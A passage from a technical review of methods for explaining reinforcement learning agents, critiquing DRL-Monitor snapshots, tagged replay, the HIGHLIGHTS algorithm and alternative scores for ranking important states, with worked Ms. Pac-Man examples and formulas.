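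The third image, in which the agent supposedly avoids a ghost, has a similar problem. Dao and colleagues took its negative weight as a sign that the agent had learned to stay away. But if the game has no negative rewards, no true return can be below zero, and a negative weight would come from an error in the network's estimate or from a correction to a similar snapshot.

Recorded games would be enough for a first test. An inspector could collect every moment when food and a dangerous ghost lie in the same direction, then count how often the agent goes that way and how often it loses a life soon after. With a simulator, the inspector could restart from those moments, force the agent to turn away and compare the final scores. If turning away does not raise the score, the agent's preference for food is not what limits its score. Testing the suggested cause would require retraining one agent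 with a more balanced buffer and another with a penalty for losing a life, then comparing both with the original. Dao and colleagues ran none of these tests in 2018, and named improving the agent and rechecking the interpretation as their next step.

### Using the snapshots to improve training

In *Evidence-Based Debugging with DRL-Monitor*, presented at a workshop of the ICLR machine learning conference, Dao and Lee (2019) describe how that step might work. A person looks through the snapshots for bad behaviour, and the learning algorithm then trains on those snapshots to correct the agent. Their case study was again Ms. Pac-Man, with the same three stages and the same diagnosis. They say the agent's bias towards food "needs to be fixed", but they report no corrected agent.

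Milani and colleagues made the same objection in their survey. They accept that the recorded snapshots can show which experiences most influenced a decision, but find it unclear how a developer would use that information alone to change the training. A developer who saw a snapshot of Ms. Pac-Man running towards a ghost could delete the experience, replay it more often or change the reward. Replaying it could even strengthen the agent's habit of running towards ghosts, if it happened to get the food and escape.

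Later in 2019, Dao and Lee, in *Relevant Experiences in Replay Buffer*, fed snapshots back into training automatically. Every 256 steps, the monitor fitted its model to the latest 256 experiences and tagged as relevant the ones it kept. Each training batch of 64 drew half its experiences from the tagged group and half from the rest. If the monitor tags 5% of the buffer, the agent replays each tagged experience 19 times as often as an untagged one. They also give the kernel settings that the 2018 paper leaves out: 0.35 for perceptions, rescaled to a common range, and 1 for actions.

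Dao and Lee tested tagged replay on 11 randomly chosen Atari games, training for 12 million steps in each. They compared it with ordinary (uniform) replay and with prioritised replay, which favours experiences where the network's estimate was furthest off. Agents learned faster with tagged replay in Boxing, Breakout, Enduro, Ice Hockey and Tennis. In Pong and Freeway, ordinary replay already reached the maximum score. Double Dunk and Fishing Derby were hard for every version, and tagging helped only slightly. The benefit appeared only after about 400,000 steps, which Dao and Lee attribute to the time the network needs to form useful perceptions.

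Dao and Lee report an average improvement of 47% over ordinary replay, using this ratio of final scores:

$$\frac{\text{tagged replay}-\text{human}}{\text{ordinary replay}-\text{human}}$$

The ratio is a poor measure because it subtracts the human score from both agents' scores before dividing them. If a human scores 100, ordinary replay 110 and tagged replay 120, the ratio is 2, a gain of 100% for a score only 9% higher. If ordinary replay scores 50 and tagged replay 75, the ratio is 0.5, so a clear improvement looks like a loss. Dao and Lee describe a correction for scores below the human level only when they compare ordinary with prioritised replay. The 47% is therefore weaker evidence of the size of the benefit than the learning curves for individual games.

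Most of those curves come from a single training run, and two runs of the same method can differ widely. Dao and Lee had the computing resources for five runs in only two games, Boxing and Enduro. Analysis of variance gave p-values of 0.000084 and 0.0012 for these games, so the differences among the three methods are unlikely to be due to chance. The test shows only that the three averages are not all equal, not that tagged replay beats each of the other two methods.

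The comparison with prioritised replay is weaker still. To save memory and computing time, every method used a buffer of 10,000 experiences, compared with 50,000 in the 2018 experiments and the million frames that Mnih and colleagues kept. Dao and Lee write that this size does not suit prioritised replay, because new experiences soon push the important ones out. They also limited the size of each training update, so an experience with a large error kept its high priority for longer. Prioritised replay sometimes did worse than ordinary replay under these conditions, but this may not hold with a buffer of normal size.

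Even a solid gain in score would be indirect evidence about the snapshots, because the monitor keeps experiences that differ from one another, so tagged replay also gives the agent more varied training data. To separate the two effects, Dao and Lee would have needed to test a version that tagged an equally varied set of experiences without using their Q-values.

Ms. Pac-Man was among the games where performance improved noticeably, but Dao and Lee did not check whether the new agent still ran towards food near ghosts. They had also changed the reward in all versions, so that the agent lost 1 point when it lost a life if it would otherwise have received nothing at that moment. This was close to the missing penalty, but because every version had it, the experiment could not show its effect.

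### Cutting the number of snapshots

By 2021 the group considered it a problem that the monitor stored too many snapshots. In *Learning Sparse Evidence-Driven Interpretation to Understand Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), reprinted in Dao's dissertation, Dao, Huff and Lee attribute the excess to the action part of the kernel, which lets the monitor store two almost identical screens if the agent's actions differed.

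One part of their two-part remedy is to have the monitor predict the state value instead of the Q-value, so actions no longer enter the fit. This also makes the method suitable for PPO. The experiments used PPO agents playing Pong and Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a bar to knock out bricks.

The other part is a mask that hides the regions of the screen that had little to do with the agent's action. The monitor measures how strongly the probability of the chosen action responds to each output of the network's first layer of image filters:

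$$r=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\partial \pi(a\mid s)}{\partial L_0(s+\epsilon_j)}$$

Here π(a | s) is the probability of the action, L₀ is the first layer's output and each εⱼ is a little random noise added to the image. Averaging over n noisy copies smooths the result. Multiplying r by the layer's output gives a map g of the regions that drove the action. The monitor rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and keeps only the parts at or above a threshold h:

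$$M=1\ \text{ where }\ \frac{g-\min g}{\max g-\min g}\ge h,\qquad M=0\ \text{ elsewhere}$$

The method then blacks out the rest of the image, passes what remains through the network and uses the resulting perception in the fit. Two screens that differ only in the hidden regions become identical, so one snapshot can represent both. At a threshold of 0, the mask hides nothing.

| Mask threshold h | Snapshots in Pong | Snapshots in Breakout | Typical value error in Breakout |
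|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 357 | 414 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 65 | 152 | 1.30 |
| 0.4 | 82 | 128 | 1.39 |
| 0.6 | 86 | 150 | 1.56 |
| 0.8 | 78 | 124 | 1.82 |

Switching the mask on accounts for almost all of the reduction in snapshots. Between thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, the number of snapshots in Breakout falls, rises and falls again, and Pong has its fewest at 0.2. The root mean squared error in Breakout rises at every step. Dao reports lower errors for Pong, where state values are smaller. Based on these figures, an inspector has little reason to set the threshold above 0.2 in Pong or 0.4 in Breakout.

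Dao also presents the 357 snapshots in Pong as a large reduction from the 764 of 2018. But the 764 were all the snapshots accumulated in storage during training, whereas the 357 are the examples in a fitted model. The 221 active snapshots are the closer comparison, and the change to state values did not reduce that number. The agent and the kernel also differed, so the experiments cannot isolate the effect of leaving out the actions.

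The perfect fit without a mask is a modest result, because the 2021 monitor and the PPO network use the same kind of formula. The network computes the state value as a weighted sum of the numbers in the perception. The monitor's linear kernel multiplies two perceptions number by number and adds up the products, so its prediction is also a weighted sum of those numbers. The monitor can therefore copy the network's values exactly once it has enough sufficiently different frames. Many different sets of frames would do equally well, so a frame's inclusion among the 414 is only weak evidence that it is important.

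The algorithm was supposed to stop when the error fell below 0.1, or after 2,000 steps if it had not. All the masked fits in Breakout have errors above 1, so they ran to the step limit, and some of the variation in the table may simply reflect where the algorithm was at that point. The agent earns 1 point per brick, so an error of 1.82 is nearly two bricks' worth of reward. Under the filter that Dao and colleagues used for Atari games in 2018, a fit with that error would pass only if the state values had a standard deviation above 18, which is unlikely with rewards this small.

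Dao judged the smaller sets by looking at examples from Breakout as the threshold rose from 0.6 to 0.8. The snapshots that stayed included a catch that saved a life, a shot at one of the few bricks left at the top and a trick shot that brought a long run of points. New ones included a missed ball and a shot at the last brick. Another attempt at the last brick, another trick shot and an ordinary catch disappeared, and Dao considered these near-copies of others in the set. A good reduction would produce changes like these, but Dao discusses only nine images and does not describe how they were chosen from sets of 124 to 150.

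At ten seconds per snapshot, an inspector needs about 21 minutes to review 124 Breakout snapshots, compared with 69 minutes for 414. But the inspector loses, among other things, the link between a snapshot and the agent's choice of action. A state value does not show whether another action would have been better. If the agent goes left on one screen and right on another, and the two screens have similar masked images and values, the monitor may keep only one of them, and the inspector will not learn that the agent was inconsistent.

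The mask creates a more serious risk, because it hides whatever the agent ignored. If the Ms. Pac-Man agent ran into ghosts because its network barely responded to them when food was near, the mask would black out the ghosts, and screens with and without them would look the same to the monitor. The snapshot representing both might well show no ghost, so the evidence of the fault would be lost. Anyone using the 2021 version to look for mistakes should also fit it without the mask and check the snapshots that appear only in that run.

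The dissertation also uses snapshots as a memory, to stop an agent from forgetting old tasks when it learns new ones. In the games Catcher and Flappy Bird, the monitor kept between 755 and 1,665 snapshots for each of five tasks, and the agent retained its earlier skills better than one trained with another method. A network can use thousands of examples, so the record doesn't have to be short enough for people to read in this application. Dao acknowledges in the conclusion that the number of snapshots must still be reduced for human readers, and proposes showing them in groups.

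### The lack of independent tests

The main advantage of recording during training is that an inspector can look for when a habit appeared. A developer could partly do this by saving copies of the network at intervals and applying another selection method to each, but would miss whatever happened between the copies.

It is unknown whether these snapshots help people understand an agent better. Dao and colleagues interpreted the images themselves in every experiment, and there is no known user study of the method. There is also no known replication by another group, or use of the method to inspect an agent since Dao's dissertation in 2022.

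Saulières still lists the papers of 2018 and 2021 among the works on critical states, together with *Visual Sparse Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) by Mishra, Dao and Lee. None of the other five works in that group builds on them. Lee's research has also moved to other topics. The list of papers in UNC Charlotte's *Publications* runs to 2025 but contains nothing on DRL-Monitor after 2021.

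A first user study could be small. One group of viewers could see 20 active snapshots from a Ms. Pac-Man agent, and another could see 20 random frames from the same stages of training. Both groups would then predict the agent's next move on new screens, including some with food and a ghost in the same direction. Until someone runs such a study, an inspector who uses DRL-Monitor should compare the snapshots with random frames to see whether the snapshots show anything the random frames do not.

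## Ranking states by how much the choice of action matters

An inspector who wants to see the agent's important decisions needs a score that compares the actions available in a state, which DRL-Monitor does not provide. Researchers have proposed several such scores, and each takes only a line of code once the Q-values or action probabilities are known. But they can rank the same states in opposite orders, so the choice of score matters.

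### Three scores and a four-action example

Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS algorithm scores a state by the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

In Ms. Pac-Man, the gap is large near a dangerous ghost. It is also large when a power pellet or an edible ghost is within reach, because a wrong move then gives up many points.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if acting at random there would turn out much worse than acting optimally. Their score replaces the worst Q-value with the average over all actions, and a state is critical if the score exceeds a threshold t:

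$$\max_a Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a)>t$$

Their other definition needs no Q-values. It counts a state as critical if the policy strongly prefers a few actions, which means that the entropy of its action probabilities is low:

$$H(s)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)<t$$

Entropy is 0 when the agent always takes the same action. With four actions it reaches its maximum, about 1.39, when all four are equally likely.

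Three hypothetical junctions in Ms. Pac-Man each have four possible moves. At junction A, three moves are about equally good and the fourth leads into a ghost. At B, only one move gains anything. At C, the choice hardly matters. A softmax policy with temperature T = 1 converts the Q-values into action probabilities, with each action's probability proportional to exp(Q/T).

| | State A | State B | State C |
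|---|---|---|---|
| Q-values | 10, 9, 9, −20 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 9.5, 9, 9 |
| Best minus worst | 30 | 10 | 1 |
| Best minus average | 8 | 7.5 | 0.625 |
| Best minus second best | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Entropy (low means critical) | 0.98 | 0.0015 | 1.29 |

Best minus worst ranks A first because A has one disastrous move. Entropy ranks B first because the agent almost always makes the one right move there. At A the agent divides its choices among three good moves, which makes the entropy fairly high, even though the worst mistake at A is three times as bad as a mistake at B. Best minus average gives A and B nearly equal scores.

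Both rankings are useful. A player who moves at random makes an acceptable move three times in four at A but only once in four at B. A clip of the agent choosing well at B is therefore better evidence of skill, while A is the better place to look for a serious mistake.

The table also includes best minus second best, which *I Don't Think So* and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* both use in their HIGHLIGHTS summaries. It gives A a score of only 1 because the agent has two other safe moves, which makes it a poor choice for checking that an agent avoids disasters. *From Actions to Words* (2025) keeps the original formula for its HIGHLIGHTS baseline, so two summaries called HIGHLIGHTS may use different scores.

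The entropy ranking also depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 10, the entropies of A, B and C are about 1.17, 1.27 and 1.39, and A becomes the most critical state. Dividing every reward by 10 while leaving the temperature at 1 has the same effect on the entropies. It would also shrink the three Q-value scores to a tenth of their size, but would not change their rankings.

### From teaching agents to summarising them

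The gap was used long before anyone summarised agents with it. Saulières credits the notion of state importance to a 1996 dissertation by Clouse, in which a learning agent could ask a teacher for advice. But Clouse used the gap to estimate the agent's confidence. If all actions had similar Q-values, confidence was low and the agent asked for help.

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, gave the gap its present meaning. They argued that a large gap in a trained agent's Q-values is a better sign that the state is important than that the agent is confident. In their experiments, a trained teacher agent watched a student agent learn and could suggest an action only a limited number of times. In Pac-Man the limit was 1,000, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. The teacher computed the gap from its own fully learned Q-values and gave advice only where the gap exceeded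 a threshold.

In Pac-Man, saving the advice for important states worked slightly but consistently better than giving it all at the start, though the difference was not significant for every pairing of teacher and student. The comparison favoured the importance rule somewhat, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the most effective one. Advice helped more when the teacher gave it only in important states where the student was about to make a mistake.

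*Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) tested both interpretations of the gap in Pac-Man. One group of students asked for advice when their own gap was above 50, treating the state as important, and another asked when it was below 30, treating the state as uncertain. The two groups' results did not differ significantly. Students did much better when the teacher used its own gap to decide when to advise and corrected only mistakes. After 200 training games, they averaged 3,056 points, against 2,688 for the next best strategy. Amir and colleagues explain that a student's Q-values are too noisy to show which states matter.

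Ofra Amir then adapted the score for HIGHLIGHTS, which summarizes an agent's behaviour for people. HIGHLIGHTS computes the gap from the Q-values of the agent under inspection rather than those of a teacher, and that agent may be closer in skill to the student than to the teacher. The teaching experiments measured how fast another program learned, so they give some reason to think that states with a large gap matter in the game, but not that seeing them helps a person understand the agent.

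### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

Amir and Amir wanted a summary of five short clips from 50 simulated games. Their algorithm selects the clips while the games are running:

1. The agent plays one step, and the program adds the state and action to a buffer that holds the most recent 40.
2. The program computes the gap for the current state.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, the state gets an entry. If the summary is full, the state must have a larger gap than the lowest entry, which it then replaces.
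4. Ten steps later, the program copies the buffer into the new entry. The clip thus contains 29 states before the key state, the key state itself and 10 states after it.
5. No other state can get an entry until 50 steps after the key state, so that clips from the same game do not overlap.

A well-played game in Torrey and Taylor's version of Pac-Man lasts about 2,000 steps. Fifty such games have about 100,000 states, of which the summary shows 200, or 0.2%. The program never has to store the rest, a design Amir and Amir chose to save time and memory. The program could also run during training without additional overhead.

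Selecting clips on the fly does not always yield the five clips around the five largest gaps. Suppose the lowest entry has a gap of 100, and a ghost approaches so that the gap rises from 120 to 180 to 300 over three steps. The algorithm creates an entry at 120 and ignores the next two states. The viewer still sees the most dangerous moment because the clip continues for ten steps, but the entry counts as 120, so a later state with a gap of 150 can replace it. An inspector who has room to store the games can avoid this by scoring every state first and then choosing in descending order of gap, still keeping the key states 50 steps apart.

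Another problem with the published pseudocode is that it does not empty the buffer between games. If Pac-Man dies fewer than ten steps after a key state, the clip continues into the start of the next game, and the viewer may not realise that the agent died. A safer version ends the clip when Pac-Man dies and marks the death.

The basic algorithm can also fill all five places in the summary with similar scenes. To address this, Amir and Amir introduced a variant that compares each new state with the most similar one already included.

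Amir and Amir's Pac-Man agents computed each Q-value as a weighted sum of seven hand-designed features, mostly distances to objects in the maze, rather than with a neural network. The algorithm works the same way with a deep Q-network, but errors in the network's estimates can then affect which states it selects.

### Many actions and continuous actions

Amir and Amir warn that the gap may make little sense in states with many possible actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one. If junction C had a fifth move worth −20, its gap would rise from 1 to 30, although the agent's decision would be no harder. A self-driving car could almost always swerve into a wall, so nearly every state would have a large gap.

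Errors in the Q-values make this worse. Suppose all actions in a state are equally good, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The true gap is zero, but the estimated gap would average about 1.1 with two actions, 2.1 with four and 5.5 with 200. In Pac-Man, where most states allow only some of the four moves, this favours junctions over corridors even when the choice of action doesn't matter. A trained agent also rarely takes the worst action, so that action's Q-value may be among the least reliable.

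Averaging reduces the problem but can hide a single disastrous action. If 199 actions are worth 10 and one is worth −20, best minus worst is 30 but best minus average is only 0.15. The low score is acceptable if the agent would take the bad action only by choosing at random, but misleading if a specific fault leads the agent to it. Amir and Amir suggest the variance of the Q-values as another score, but a single bad action among 200 has little weight there too. A simple precaution is to compute both differences and look separately at states where only best minus worst is large.

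Continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, cannot all be listed. Huang and colleagues trained a simulated car to steer with any value from −1 to 1. To score its states, they divided this range into 200 equal parts and computed the Q-value of each. This works for a single control, but a robot arm with seven joints would have ten million combinations even with only ten settings per joint.

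For such an agent, best minus average is the easier score to approximate. An inspector can average the Q-values of a few hundred random actions and subtract the result from the Q-value of the agent's own action. Random sampling works much less well for best minus worst, because it can easily miss a rare disastrous action.

Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*, avoid dividing up the actions by comparing two agents in the same situations. At each step, they add up the squared differences between the two agents' controls:

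$$d_a=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\pi^{(1)}(s)_i-\pi^{(2)}(s)_i\right]^2$$

A search program then varies the surroundings, such as the movements of a crowd around a robot, to find scenes where the agents act differently and end up far apart. The final distance matters because two agents that alternate between opposite moves can differ at every step and still arrive at the same place. The method needs no Q-values, but it requires two agents to compare. It would also miss a dangerous mistake that both agents make in the same way, because the difference between them would be zero.

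### Agents that misjudge what matters

A poor agent may not have learned which states are dangerous. If its estimate for the ghost move at junction A were 8 instead of −20, the gap would be 2, and HIGHLIGHTS would probably leave the junction out of the summary, even though the agent is most likely to die there. The Ms. Pac-Man agent that Dao and colleagues criticised for overvaluing food might be such a case. If it underestimated the danger of nearby ghosts, a ranking by its own Q-values would tend to omit the states that reveal this error.

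Amir and Amir suspected a milder form of this problem in their own study, where viewers clearly preferred HIGHLIGHTS clips to random ones only for the best-trained agent. They also offered a simpler explanation, which is that the weaker agents had fewer skills to show. Their proposed remedy is to combine the importance scores of several agents. Different agents may have Q-values on different scales, so someone has to rescale them first. *I Don't Think So* uses the lowest and highest Q-values that appear for each agent:

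$$Q'=\frac{Q-Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max}-Q_{\min}}$$

It then compares where the two agents' decisions lead by adding both agents' values for a state. This reduces the effect of one agent's poor estimate if the other's is accurate, but it does not help if both make the same error.

A second agent can also help find blind spots. If a better agent's Q-values show a large gap at junction A and the inspected agent's do not, the inspected agent may have a blind spot there. Averaging the two gaps would partly hide this difference. When no better agent is available, the inspector can at least watch the clip before every lost life or crash, which requires only a recording and does not depend on the agent's estimates.

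Simulation can replace the agent's estimates with measured returns, but even accurate Q-values only describe how well this agent would do after each action. A weak agent may get caught a few steps later whichever way it turns, so the measured gap would be small even in a position from which a good player could escape. A small gap can mean either that nothing is at stake or that the agent is about to fail anyway, and the state value helps distinguish the two. At junction C, the agent expects about 10 points whatever it does, whereas in a hopeless position it would expect almost none.

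### Agents that look certain everywhere

Reinforcement learning often produces a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, even if another would do equally well. At junction C, such an agent would always choose the move worth 10 over the move worth 9.5. The policy's entropy would be 0 there, as at A and B, so every state would look critical.

Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards the agent for acting randomly where it can afford to. SAC maximises the expected value of

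$$\sum_t \gamma^t\left[r_t+\alpha H(s_t)\right]$$

where α sets how much the entropy bonus counts. An agent trained in this way acts almost at random when little is at stake and becomes decisive when the choice matters, so its entropy carries information.

An agent can earn the entropy bonus for random choices that have no effect. Huang and colleagues found the Q-value score more reliable than entropy, because a policy may learn to exploit details such as the clipping of actions. For example, if the simulator treats any steering command above 1 as exactly 1, the agent can spread its commands widely between 1 and 5 and collect the bonus while the car makes the same sharp turn each time. The entropy is then high even though the agent has in effect settled on one action.

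The bonus also changes the agent's behaviour. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a small example in which the agent can move from the initial state to a good state or a bad one. It loses 20 points if it fails after the good state, but only 1 if it fails after the bad state. The good state requires precise actions, so the agent can act less randomly there and earns less of the bonus. SAC learned to go to the bad state, while PPO learned to go to the good one. If a developer adds an entropy bonus to make an agent easier to inspect, the resulting agent may therefore not behave like the original. For an existing agent that looks certain everywhere, a score based on Q-values is the better choice.

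Recent work on language-model agents appears to contradict the entropy rule. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that answer questions by searching the web over several steps. For each of 294 states from 70 tasks, they sampled several actions from the agent's own policy, let the agent finish the task after each one without further randomness, and measured the standard deviation of the final reward. The choice of action had almost no effect on the result in more than half the states, while about 10% of states had a standard deviation above 0.4. The states with large effects had higher entropy than the others, whereas Huang and colleagues associate critical states with low entropy.

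Huang and colleagues look for states where a wrong action would lead to a much worse outcome, even if the agent would almost never take it, whereas Shen and colleagues count only actions the agent is likely to take. In the four-action example, with Q-values standing in for final rewards, the standard deviation under the softmax policy is about 0.49 at A, 0.43 at C and 0.12 at B. Junction B comes last because the agent nearly always makes the right move there. The ghost at A has almost no effect because the agent's chance of moving into it is less than one in a trillion.

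High entropy is also only a rough guide to large effects in the search agents. The reported effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.42, means that a randomly chosen high-impact state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen low-impact one about 71% of the time, ignoring ties. Shen and colleagues wanted to concentrate training on high-impact states, and a rough guide may be enough for that. An inspector could use both ends of the scale, checking low-entropy states for mistakes the agent is sure about and high-entropy states for places where it might act differently next time.

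### Agents without Q-values

An inspector has to estimate a PPO agent's Q-values before computing the gap. Huang and colleagues point out that one simulated step per action is enough. The simulator takes the action, and the Q-value is roughly the reward received plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

$$Q(s,a)\approx r+\gamma V(s')$$

If the game has random elements, the inspector needs to repeat the step and average the results. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) did this for Pac-Man by averaging over the ghost's possible moves, though its formula has no discount factor.

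One-step estimates take little computation. With four moves and ten repetitions, each state takes 40 simulated steps, so scoring 100,000 states takes 4 million. Playing every game to the end with 100 repetitions per move would take 40 million complete games. However, one-step estimates rely on the network's state values, which may be wrong in exactly the situations an inspector cares about. A reasonable compromise is to rank all states by one-step estimates, then replay the top few hundred and a random sample of the rest to the end. If several states in the random sample have large gaps, the one-step ranking has missed too many of the states that matter.

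Step length also affects the gap. In a game that runs at many steps per second, an agent can usually correct one wrong step on the next, so the gap may be tiny even at a junction where the chosen direction decides the game. Forcing the alternative action for several consecutive steps represents a wrong turn more realistically, but the result is no longer a Q-value in the usual sense. The inspector should report how many steps the alternative lasted, because forcing it for longer generally produces larger gaps.

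### Multiplying the gap by closeness to the goal

In December 2025, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, proposed changing the score so that it could rank whole trajectories. They multiply the gap in each state by a second factor and average the products over the trajectory:

$$I_\tau=\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\Delta Q(s)\,R(s,a)$$

Here ΔQ is the gap between the best and worst Q-values. The version of R that worked best is meant to measure how close the agent is to its goal, by dividing the value of the state by the value of the final state:

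$$R=\left|\frac{V(s)}{V(s_{\text{final}})}\right|$$

Clifford and colleagues tested this on PPO agents in LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft within 1,000 steps. They collected trajectories throughout training to include both good and bad attempts. They then compared the five highest-ranked trajectories under each version of the score.

| Factor multiplied by the gap | Average reward | Average length in steps |
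|---|---|---|
| None | 116.87 | 1,000 |
| Size of the error in the Q-value estimate | 117.37 | 1,000 |
| State value, rescaled to a known range | 120.59 | 1,000 |
| Certainty of the policy, from its entropy | 121.27 | 871 |
| Advantage of the chosen action over the average one | 188.12 | 433.2 |
| State value divided by the final state's value | 207.13 | 319.2 |

The new score selected successful landings, while the gap alone selected trajectories that ran out of time. In Acrobot, where the agent must swing a two-part pendulum to a certain height, the difference was small. The selected trajectories averaged 68.8 steps with the new score and 70.0 with the gap alone.

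Clifford and colleagues also ran counterfactual rollouts from every state along the best trajectory found with each score. In LunarLander, every change to the trajectory found with the new score lowered the reward, while some changes to the trajectory found with the gap alone raised it. They conclude that the new score is better at finding and explaining optimal behaviour.

The figures support the claim about finding high rewards in LunarLander, but they come from only five trajectories per score and have no measure of spread. They also don't show why the score works. Two factors in the table use the state value to measure closeness to the goal, and only one of them helped. Dividing the state value by the final state's value measures closeness only if values are positive and rise towards the goal. In Acrobot, the agent loses a point for each step before the goal. If the state value rose from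 −60 at the start to −1 at the end, the factor would fall from 60 to 1 as the agent approached its goal.

The comparison also doesn't test HIGHLIGHTS, which looks for single states with a large gap, because the baseline here averages the gap over the whole trajectory. A spacecraft that hovers near the ground for 1,000 steps could have a high average, since a wrong move at almost any time could make it crash.

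More importantly, selecting the best behaviour is a different aim from finding revealing or faulty behaviour. Someone who only wants the trajectories with the highest reward can sort them by reward, without an importance score. An inspector may learn more from a lander that hovers until time runs out, but the closeness factor ranks such cases lower. If two states both have a gap of 30, and the agent's value is 5 in the first and 50 in the second, the new score is ten times as high for the second when both trajectories end at the same value, even though the first is the state where the agent is predicted to do badly.

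Trajectories collected during training come from many earlier versions of the agent, so a good landing by one of them does not show that the final version would land equally well. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking is less useful for a fully trained agent, whose trajectories are nearly all of similar quality, and suggest looking for the few critical states within a single trajectory instead. An inspector approving a finished agent should therefore generate new trajectories from that agent, rank their states by the gap, and look separately at the trajectories with the lowest rewards.

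## Choosing a set of moments that covers the agent's behaviour

Someone who ranks all states by the gap between their best and worst Q-values and keeps the top five may see the same situation five times, because the ranking scores each state independently of the others in the summary. If the largest gaps in Ms. Pac-Man occur when a ghost is about to corner the player, the summary will be full of narrow escapes and won't show how the agent uses power pellets. HIGHLIGHTS keeps key states at least 50 steps apart, but the five clips can still show nearly identical escapes from five different games.

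### Replacing only the most similar clip

Amir and Amir's variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, changes one comparison. In the basic algorithm, a new state competes with the lowest-scoring entry in the full summary. In HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, it competes with the entry it most resembles:

1. The program computes the gap for the new state.
2. It finds the most similar key state in the summary, for example by the Euclidean distance between their features.
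3. If the new state has the larger gap, its clip replaces that entry. Otherwise the summary stays as it is.

Suppose a summary with three places holds a narrow escape with a gap of 300, a chase after an edible ghost with a gap of 180 and a power pellet with a gap of 120. A second escape then occurs with a gap of 250. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the power pellet with the second escape, whereas HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would compare the two escapes and reject the second.

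This rule protects variety that is already in the summary, but it does not guarantee any. If all three entries were escapes with gaps of around 300, a power pellet with a gap of 120 would be rejected because the escape closest to it had a larger gap. The outcome also depends on the order of events. The basic algorithm admits any state until the summary is full, so its first five entries come from about the first 200 steps of the first game. If HIGHLIGHTS-DIV starts the same way, each later state can enter only by replacing one of these five or its replacement. Two quite different situations may both be closest to the same entry, and then only one of them can stay in the summary.

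An inspector who has stored all the states can again choose them in descending order of gap, skipping any state closer than a set distance to one already chosen. The result no longer depends on the order of play, although someone still has to set the distance.

### One state from each cluster

Huang and colleagues grouped the critical states before choosing any. They did this for two agents that steered a simulated car through traffic:

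1. They ran the agent for 10,000 steps.
2. They kept the most critical 10%, which is 1,000 states.
3. For each of these, they took the output of the network's last hidden layer, which is the agent's perception of the state.
4. They sorted the perceptions into ten clusters with k-means++. This algorithm starts from ten spread-out centres, assigns each state to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cluster and repeats.
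5. They showed viewers the most critical state from each cluster.

Every cluster is represented, whatever the order of events. But the algorithm produces ten clusters even if there are only four kinds of situation, so it may split one common situation into several clusters. Each cluster gets one image whether it contains 400 states or three, so the display should also give the cluster's size. The image shows the most critical state in the cluster, which is an extreme case, so a second image of the state nearest the centre would show what the others look like.

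Clustering moments by the agent's own perceptions can leave out things the agent overlooks. If a car's network barely responds to motorcycles, scenes with and without one will fall into the same cluster, and the viewer may never see a motorcycle. Clustering by the simulator's record of what is on the road avoids this.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* objects more broadly that summaries built from clusters usually lack a formal way to check whether they reflect the agent's decisions or apply to new situations. A viewer can see ten different images and still be unable to predict what the agent will do next.

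### Choosing examples from which a viewer could recover the policy

Another approach makes prediction the aim of the selection. It assumes a model of how the viewer reasons, and looks for the examples from which that model would best recover the agent's policy. Researchers call this machine teaching. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write the task as

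$$\max_{T}\ \rho\big(\hat\pi(T,M),\,\pi^*\big)\quad\text{subject to } |T|=k$$

Here T is the summary of k state-action pairs, M is the model of the viewer, π̂ is the policy M infers from T, π\* is the agent's real policy, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

In the simplest model of a viewer, called imitation, the viewer expects the agent to do what it did in similar states. Lage and colleagues treat the states as points in a network whose links are weighted by similarity, and predict actions in unseen states by spreading the known actions along the links. If an unseen state's only links are to a state where the agent went left, with a similarity of 0.9, and one where it went right, with a similarity of 0.3, the model gives left a probability of 0.9 / 1.2, or 75%. The program builds the summary one example at a time, each time adding the one that leaves the fewest wrong predictions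 in the remaining states. DRL-Monitor also generalises from similar examples, but to approximate the agent's Q-values rather than its actions.

In the other model, viewers infer the agent's reward function from its behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, and then plan as the agent would. Sandy Huang, David Held and others used this model in 2017 to choose examples of a robot's behaviour that would best help people tell its true reward function from other possible ones.

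*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) illustrates this inference with a delivery robot. The robot loses 1 point per action and 3 points for crossing mud, but the viewer does not know these numbers. In one demonstration, the robot takes two extra actions to avoid a patch of mud, so the penalty for mud must be at least the penalty for two actions. In another, avoiding the mud would take four extra actions, and the robot drives through it. If its path crosses a single patch, the penalty for mud is at most the penalty for four actions. Together, the two demonstrations place the mud penalty between two and four times the penalty for one action. Demonstrations on routes with no mud nearby would reveal nothing about the mud penalty, however many the viewer saw.

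Each demonstration limits the possible rewards in this way. If the reward is a weighted sum of features such as mud and actions, a choice of action a over a′ implies

$$w^\top\left(\mu^{(s,a)}-\mu^{(s,a')}\right)\ge 0$$

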